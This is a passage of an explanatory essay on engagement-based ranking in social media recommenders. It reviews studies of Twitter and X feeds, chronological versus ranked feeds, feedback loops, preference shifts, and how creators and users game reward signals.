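Theory can't show whether these failures happen in practice. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested Twitter's ranked feed with 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the feed would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. They judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets. For political tweets, they also judged the slant and any hostility towards the opposing side, and said how the tweet made them feel about each side.

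| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards a political opponent | +0.24 |
| Readers' view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
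| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The ranked feed made people happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would make people happier and reduce the other three emotions, on the theory that pleasant feelings bring users back. The language model GPT-4 rated the tweets' content much as the participants did, so their own politics can't easily explain the results.

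The last two rows are the most relevant to welfare, and they don't support condemning engagement rewards outright. Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the ranked feed chose, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Politics is also the area in which Facebook decided to stop promoting posts for their predicted comments and shares.

The audit covered a brief period, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The ranked feed could also include accounts that people didn't follow, so the comparison combines the effect of ranking with the effect of these recommendations. People rating twenty tweets one by one are also more reflective than people scrolling normally, though this partly suits the study because the ratings were meant to capture what people want on reflection.

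Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, analysed more than 10 million posts on seven platforms. They found that a user's posts linking to lower-quality news sites consistently drew more engagement than the same user's posts linking to higher-quality sites, even on left-leaning platforms. Comparing posts by the same user largely removes the effect of audience size. The study doesn't show that people regretted engaging.

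### Users' values and X's feed

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues examined whether the same platform, now called X, promotes posts that express what its users care about (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values from a standard psychological theory, such as caring, tradition and personal power. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that posts expressed.

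The researchers then took the posts from accounts each person followed and estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed. This avoids the audit's problem with strangers' posts. The feed favoured posts about following rules, the security of society and tradition. It demoted posts about caring, dependability and concern for others, but it didn't simply reward selfishness, because it also demoted posts about personal success and power.

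Epstein and colleagues measured alignment by correlating a person's ranking of the 19 values with the order in which the feed, or the person's own behaviour, favoured them. A score of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the feed amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values users thought it amplified | 0.03 | 0.16 |
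| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Across all users, the score was 0.30 for posts from accounts they followed, with no difference by party, and −0.15 for posts the feed amplified. Users had chosen accounts that broadly shared their values, but the ranking weakly favoured posts that conflicted with those values. A second study found a similar score for amplified posts among Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one among Republicans (0.04), so the feed may be close to neutral for them.

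Replies could explain the mismatch. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises the study as finding that people engage more with content they disagree with, but the figures don't support so broad a claim. Likes and reposts, which made up most of the engagement, matched people's values fairly well. Only replies didn't, and they made up 6.8% of engagement events. However, Twitter's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At 27 times, replies would count about twice as much in total as all other engagement, if every other event counted as much as a like.

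The direct evidence for this explanation is thin. The analysis covered 961 engagement events from 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies, divided between supporters of different parties. Epstein and colleagues say their results are consistent with the explanation but that it still needs a larger causal test.

X may have run a similar test itself. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded that predicted replies had been the largest reason people saw "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. The company had recently given the reply prediction a 15-fold boost for friends' posts, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Outsiders can't check the size of the effect without a definition of ragebait or any published data. But Bier had run the product, so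 his admission is some evidence that a single weight in the formula was responsible for much of the ragebait people saw.

A mismatch in values also does not necessarily reduce welfare. Someone who ranks security low may still want to read about a burglary in the next street. The Twitter audit's question, whether people wanted to see tweets like the one shown, is a closer measure of welfare.

### Feeds without ranking

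The most familiar alternative to an engagement reward is a chronological feed, and people use it less. In Twitter's own experiments, ranking increased the time people spent on the platform. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes an independent experiment in 2023 with nearly 5,000 American Twitter users. Over seven weeks, switching from the chronological to the ranked feed increased engagement.

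In September 2026, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told journalists in Australia that when people switch to a chronological feed, engagement can drop by as much as 50% and satisfaction scores drop sharply. He said posts from companies, brands and publishers overwhelm such a feed. At the time, Australia was consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off.

Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, objects that the Australian law is meant to reduce time on the platform. This answers Mosseri's point about engagement but not his stronger point about satisfaction. Constantin responds better to the complaint about brands, arguing that professional accounts post so much partly because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. Outsiders can't examine Instagram's satisfaction scores, but the scores are consistent with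 the Twitter audit, in which people slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall.

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a 2026 American poll in which 46% preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones. A poll can't show whether heavy users like algorithmic ranking because it suits them or are heavy users because of the ranking.

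A chronological feed is a weak baseline, because beating it shows only that some ranking is better than none. An engagement-ranked feed could satisfy people more than a chronological one and still satisfy them much less than a feed ranked for satisfaction. Neither Mosseri's figures nor the poll compare engagement ranking with satisfaction ranking.

### Why well-being rarely moves

In experiments, large changes in ranking seldom make people noticeably happier, as platform staff at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had observed. If engagement rewards did serious harm, one would expect a clearer improvement. A 2023 study of the Facebook and Instagram algorithms by Guess and colleagues, cited by Milli and colleagues, found no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. Lerman blames these systems for a range of harms but acknowledges that the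 causal effect of social media on mental health is still disputed, although heavier use and poorer mental health tend to go together.

These results make it unlikely that changing one person's ranking has a large average effect on that person within a few weeks, but they leave several other possibilities open.

One is an effect too small to detect. Health, work and family all influence well-being, so individual answers vary widely. With n people in each of two groups, a difference reaches twice its standard error only if it is at least

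$$d = 2\sqrt{2/n}$$

standard deviations. With 1,000 people per group, d is 0.09. Detecting an effect of 0.02 takes 20,000 people per group, all of whom have to answer a survey. An effect of that size would hardly matter to any one person, but might matter across a billion.

Averages can also hide harm to a minority. If 10% of users lose 0.2 standard deviations of well-being and everyone else gains 0.02, the average falls by 0.002 standard deviations. No realistic experiment would detect a change that small.

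The design of the experiments also affects their results, because they change the feed for only some people and creators keep writing posts to suit the old formula. Milli and colleagues point out that participants in the study by Guess and colleagues who switched to a chronological feed still read posts written to rank well on engagement. Some effects also take longer to appear than most experiments last, as the reversals at YouTube and Facebook showed.

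Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect when they used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds on X. According to an expert comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, this shifted feelings towards the opposing party by about two degrees on a "feeling thermometer", roughly as much as three years of ordinary change. Milli and colleagues report that moving the hostile posts down didn't reduce how much people liked and shared. The browser-extension experiment targeted one kind of content directly, which may be why it found an effect where a general change of algorithm did not.

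### Ranking by what people say they want

If engagement is a poor guide to welfare, platforms can ask users what they want instead, as they already do on a small scale when they train models on survey answers. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on such answers. From the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated, they kept the ten that scored highest on whether the user wanted to see such tweets. This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisan and hostile content than Twitter's ranked feed. Some of the emotional improvement follows from the method, because people will probably say no to more tweets like one that has just annoyed them.

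The political improvement was less impressive than it looked. The simulated feed, which reflected readers' own choices, was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It was less hostile because it left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

The ranking had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by an engagement formula, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side to keep. Readers could answer only yes, indifferent or no, so many tweets tied, and the researchers initially broke the ties at random. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead, hostile content fell sharply without increasing the share of posts from the reader's own side. The tilt toward the reader's own side may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues cite research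 on Facebook in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group.

People's answers can also reflect what they aspire to rather than what they choose. Netflix members gave serious documentaries five stars but watched comedies. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually want with recommendations based on what they would ideally want. People were less likely to choose the recommendations based on their ideal preferences and enjoyed them less. But they felt that their time was better spent, felt better off, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

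Which group was better off depends on what counts as welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues would go by the reflective judgement. But enjoyment is surely part of welfare, and someone who laughs at a silly video and never regrets it has lost nothing. Being "more inclined" to use a service again is also a stated intention, so it is open to the same doubt as the original answers. A longer experiment that counted return visits and payments would be more convincing.

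### Choosing for someone else

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to measure people's considered judgement by having them choose for another person. They first gave young American adults one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as usual. The participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but didn't engage with them more than with low-quality ones.

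The study excluded the four people who didn't have this gap, so it can't show how common the gap is. The test for a gap was also easy to meet. Participants qualified if they engaged with low-quality news after giving that category one coin or less, and an even split would have given each post only 1.25 coins.

In the second part, 20 participants aged 19 to 24 each designed a feed for one of three fictional people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They picked and ordered posts from a set of 15 and explained their choices. Kim and colleagues then showed them the same posts in order of total engagement. The participants' feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top and resembled the engagement order less than randomly ordered feeds did. The participants also considered their own feeds more satisfying.

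These feeds mixed political views about as much as the engagement order did, whereas the simulated feed in the Twitter audit displaced posts from the other political side. People may be more even-handed when choosing for others than for themselves. The difference may also arise because interviewers had just asked participants which values should guide a feed, and the 15 posts were politically mixed by design. Choosing for others shows what people think a good feed looks like, but nobody had to read these feeds, so it is unknown whether even their designers would have enjoyed them.

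People can't rate every post, which is a practical obstacle to all these methods. Ranking by declared values avoids this by asking people once about their general priorities. A browser extension from the team that studied X reorders a person's feed this way. In its simplest form, the scoring formula would have one term for each value, multiplying how important the user says the value is by how strongly a language model judges the post to express it. The user can see and change every weight, which is rarely true of an engagement formula.

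The list of values doesn't account for quality or tone, however. An appeal for volunteers at a food bank and a furious attack on a politician for neglecting the poor may both express caring, and both would rise in the feed. An operator could add a separate term for hostility, much as Milli and colleagues did with their ties, but the operator, not the user, would then decide to include it. A feed that closely matches someone's values may also become narrow. Epstein told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" are a real danger, but speculated that many people care about seeing diverse content. The Twitter audit gives some reason to doubt that speculation, at least on politics.

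## How rewards change users and creators

When people rate twenty tweets for a study, they judge existing posts by their existing tastes. Once a platform ranks posts by a reward, the ranking affects the logs that train the next model, readers' tastes, and the posts that creators decide to make. These changes can make a reward that was a fair measure at launch less accurate.

### Small leads that grow

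Recommenders regularly retrain on data that their own choices have influenced. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) calls this problem *algorithmic confounding*. For example, two equally good videos, A and B, might each please 10% of viewers. In a trial, 100 people see each video, and by chance A gets 11 likes and B gets 9. The system then ranks the videos by total likes. In each later round, the top-ranked video gets 800 views and the other gets 200.

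| Stage | Total likes for A | Total likes for B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| After round 1 | 91 | 29 | 62 |
| After round 2 | 171 | 49 | 122 |

Dividing likes by views almost removes the difference, since the rates are 10.1% and 9.8%. But this works only while B still gets views. If 12% of viewers would like B but its rate so far is 9%, a system that shows only the video with the higher rate will keep showing A, whose rate settles near 10%. B never gets the views that would correct its rate. Logs from such a system are also a poor test of a replacement, because recommenders that resemble the old one score better on them.

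Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, showed how much luck can affect a song's success. They had 14,341 people choose among 48 unknown songs. Some people saw only the names of songs and bands. The others were split among eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Sorting the songs by downloads, a crude form of recommendation, strengthened both effects. Even so, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a similar experiment with 12,207 people, the site displayed a false, inverted order of popularity, and for most songs the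 false popularity became real over time.

Simulations can follow a recommender through many rounds of retraining. *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (Burghardt and Lerman, 2022) found that an item's popularity varied widely between runs of the same simulation. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening with eight recommenders that retrained every month. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient for Amazon products was 0.71 when simulated users ignored recommendations and 0.95 when they always followed them. The changes were much smaller for music.

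Each simulated user's consumption also became less varied over time, which the paper attributes to the feedback loop. But the decline followed a similar path however often users took recommendations. It may therefore result more from how simulated users choose for themselves, since 40% of the options they choose from come from their own past consumption.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a possible case of recommendations changing users' behaviour on a large Chinese short-video platform. For about a week in 2022, the platform raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It did this only between 1 and 5 a.m., for a random group of users, and for at most one video per person. Use of the app during those hours rose by 14.75%, and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign.

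According to the paper, the recommender had rarely shown celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them, so it had no data on this demand. The reminders supplied that data, and the system then recommended more entertainment. The randomised comparison shows that the reminders increased use, but not that they did so in this way, because a week of later nights could also have changed people's habits directly. Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommendations rose by 3.9% for games but only 0.6% for celebrity entertainment, which counts slightly against the explanation. The platform could test the explanation by running the campaign for another group and keeping that group's responses out of training.

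### Making users easier to predict

A recommender can also increase its reward by changing what people like. Suppose a user has broad tastes, and each recommendation earns 0.5 on average because the system often guesses wrong. Five videos on one narrow subject would earn 0.3 each, but would leave the user so keen on it that every later video earned 0.8. Over 20 videos, serving the user's existing tastes earns 20 × 0.5 = 10, while changing them earns 5 × 0.3 + 15 × 0.8 = 13.5. A system that considers only the next response (γ = 0) serves the existing tastes, but one that maximises the long-term total changes them, although nobody designed it to, because the reward doesn't depend on which tastes the user ends up with.

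In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used simulated users to show how recommendations can change people's tastes. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the recommendations to satisfy, and users with certain tastes chose more predictably than others. The researchers judged the recommendations by the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

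| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on immediate reward | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained on long-term reward | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained on the long-term total of all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

An ordinary engagement reward includes only the first column. The second recommender scored best on that measure, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the tastes people started with. Training on immediate reward shifted tastes in the same direction, though less strongly, so a short horizon doesn't eliminate the problem.

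The third recommender did much better on the two added scores, which is unsurprising because it trained on them. It also lost 30% of the engagement, far more than the fractions of a per cent that platforms usually test for. Its standard for natural change, a comparison with random recommendations, is questionable too. If a good recommender led someone to discover and love opera, that would count as a departure from their natural tastes.

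*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes capping how far a system may shift preferences in one step and setting a budget for the total shift compared with a baseline. This would allow gradual change, but someone would still have to choose the baseline and the budget.

The results in the table all come from simulations that the researchers designed so that changing users' tastes would increase the reward. Carroll and colleagues point out that nobody had measured how much recommenders change tastes in practice. Retention systems such as Kuaishou's RLUR optimise long-term rewards, but the results reported from their live tests were for visits and engagement, which could rise whether the system served people's tastes or changed them.

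### Switching X's feed on and off

The 2023 experiment in which ranking increased engagement on X also tested whether the feed changed its users. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) reports the results. The researchers paid American users to keep a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand, so the experiment measured the effect of switching the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

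| Outcome (change in standard deviations) | Switching the ranked feed on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news overall | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.17* | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The asterisks mark statistically significant effects. People who switched to the ranked feed gave more priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. They also became more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Neither switch had a significant effect on well-being.

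The most important result for the reward is that the recommender influenced whom people followed, because recommenders use follows as a signal. The new follows also affected what people would see without the algorithm. After seven weeks of the ranked feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts available in a person's chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher than in the group that had never switched. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching the algorithm off did so little because people kept the accounts they had found through it.

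That is plausible, but the two columns cover different people. Those who started on the chronological feed had chosen to turn the ranking off, and may react to it differently from people who accepted the default. A stronger test would turn the ranking on and then off again for the same people. The experiment also tested X's whole algorithm, so it doesn't show that the engagement reward, rather than some other rule, caused the conservative tilt.

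Ranking may also change what people regard as normal. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports that engagement ranking distorted what people learned about social norms in four preregistered studies with 7,295 participants on a simulated social network.

### What creators learn to make

Creators also learn from a value formula which posts will reach people, even if they can only infer the weights from experience. A writer might choose between a calm post, which 5% of readers would like and 0.2% would reply to, and a provocative one, which 3% would like and 1% would reply to. If a reply and a like are each worth one point, the calm post scores higher, at 0.052 to 0.040. If a reply is instead worth 27 likes, as in Twitter's 2023 code, the provocative post scores higher, at 0.30 to 0.10.

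Watch time creates a similar incentive to pad videos. If viewers watch three minutes of a four-minute tutorial but four and a half minutes of a ten-minute version, the longer one earns 50% more reward for the same information. Creators can also ask for the signal directly. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that creators encourage followers to like posts or send direct messages because the creators believe the algorithm rewards it. Retailers may offer entry to a prize draw in return for a review.

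Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that persuasion research has neglected how ranking changes what people post. Ranking rewards some messages, the people who post learn what spreads, and the supply of messages gradually changes for everyone. Experiments that change only some people's feeds can miss this shift.

Newspapers provide one of the few measured cases. Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, compared print headlines with the Facebook posts for the same articles, and scored the political slant of each by how often Democrats and Republicans in Congress used its phrases. On July 19, 2022, Facebook announced that it was reducing political content in its feeds. Before the announcement, each extra point of slant in a print headline was associated with a gap between headline and post that was about 0.71 points wider.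 In the three weeks afterwards, this fell to 0.41. The difference in emotional tone did not change. Average views per post fell by 27%, but engagement per view stayed about the same, which suggests that newspapers were responding to the platform and not to a sudden change in readers' tastes.

The slant measure is crude. In Shen's example, a *New York Times* post scores as strongly left-leaning because it includes the phrase "Affordable Care Act", while the print headline scores as neutral because it shortens this to "Care Act". Few readers would see a difference in slant between the two. Random errors like this wouldn't easily explain a change right after the announcement, but they make the size of the effect hard to interpret.

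Shen also estimates that Facebook's algorithm roughly tripled the return newspapers get from slant, and that changing the algorithm could remove about 90% of the slant they add online. These figures are less certain because they come from an economic model in which newspapers adjust their slant only to gain views and engagement.

When creators adapt to a reward, engagement becomes weaker evidence of what people want. If most posts about a local election are furious, someone who cares about the election has little choice but to read them, and their reading history will look like a preference for furious posts. Stewart, Arechar and colleagues argue in *The distorting effects of producer strategies* that, for a related reason, engagement does not reveal people's preferences for misinformation.

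### Users who train the feed

Users adapt too. Someone who wants more videos about a niche hobby may like and finish every one that appears, including the dull ones. Their likes are then requests for future videos and poor evidence of whether they enjoyed the current one. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models the opposite tactic, in which people deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their tastes from drifting. A recommender would probably count this as a lack of interest.

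Some people try to change other users' feeds. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had interacted with or avoided content for this purpose. Organised campaigns do the same on a larger scale. In TikTok's book communities, for example, users have promoted marginalised authors whose work they believe the algorithm suppresses.

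Fedorova and colleagues use a mathematical model to show when such *collective uprating* works. A recommender with limited data can learn only the strongest patterns in people's ratings. If most users like popular books and a few like niche ones, the niche pattern may be too weak to learn, so the system recommends popular books to everyone. When enough mainstream readers rate a niche book higher than their own taste warrants, the pattern becomes strong enough to learn, and the book's fans start to get suitable recommendations. If the mainstream readers exaggerate too much, the system treats them as niche readers and their own recommendations get worse.

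The researchers also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a book-rating site. Recommendations improved significantly for the niche readers the campaign was meant to help, and overall accuracy fell very little. But the simulated campaign included 80% of the users who mainly read popular books, far more than a real one would be likely to recruit.

Uprating improves the recommendations by making the data less truthful. It helps only if the organisers are right about what other people want. A publisher could use the same method to promote a book that nobody wants, and the ratings would look the same in the logs. A platform could get much of the benefit more safely by showing niche books to a random sample of users and learning from their honest responses. But it may see no need to, because in the model a successful campaign also increases engagement. A platform that measures engagement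 would therefore record the users' protest as an improvement.

### Who can game each source

How easily people can manipulate a reward depends on who produces the signal and what a false one costs.

| Source | Who can distort it most easily | How | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| User statements: likes, ratings, reports | Creators, sellers, organised users | Requests for likes, prizes for reviews, false reports | Limits on how much each account counts |
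| User statements: random surveys | The operator | Choosing a question that gets convenient answers | Outsiders can't choose who gets a survey |
| User behaviour | Creators | Padding, provocation, misleading titles | Very little, since real people do the watching |
| Business outcomes: purchases | Sellers | Buying their own products | Fees and the cost of each sale |
| Business outcomes: return visits | The operator | Notifications, obstacles to cancelling | One creator has little influence on visits |
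| Operator objectives: diversity | Creators, if they label their own items | Labelling near-copies as different subjects | Labels that the operator assigns or checks |

Random surveys are much harder for a creator to game than likes. A creator who persuades 10,000 fans to press "like" gains 10,000 likes. On the video platform that showed a questionnaire on 0.5% of views, fewer than 2% of the questionnaires got a click, so one view by each of those fans would produce 50 questionnaires and about one answer.

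But platforms rank by predicted survey answers, and Meta's interest model predicts them largely from expected behaviour, such as long views and likes. A creator who learns to produce that behaviour can raise the predicted answer without changing how viewers actually answer. The error lasts until the platform collects enough new answers to retrain the model, and it may never collect enough about a small channel.
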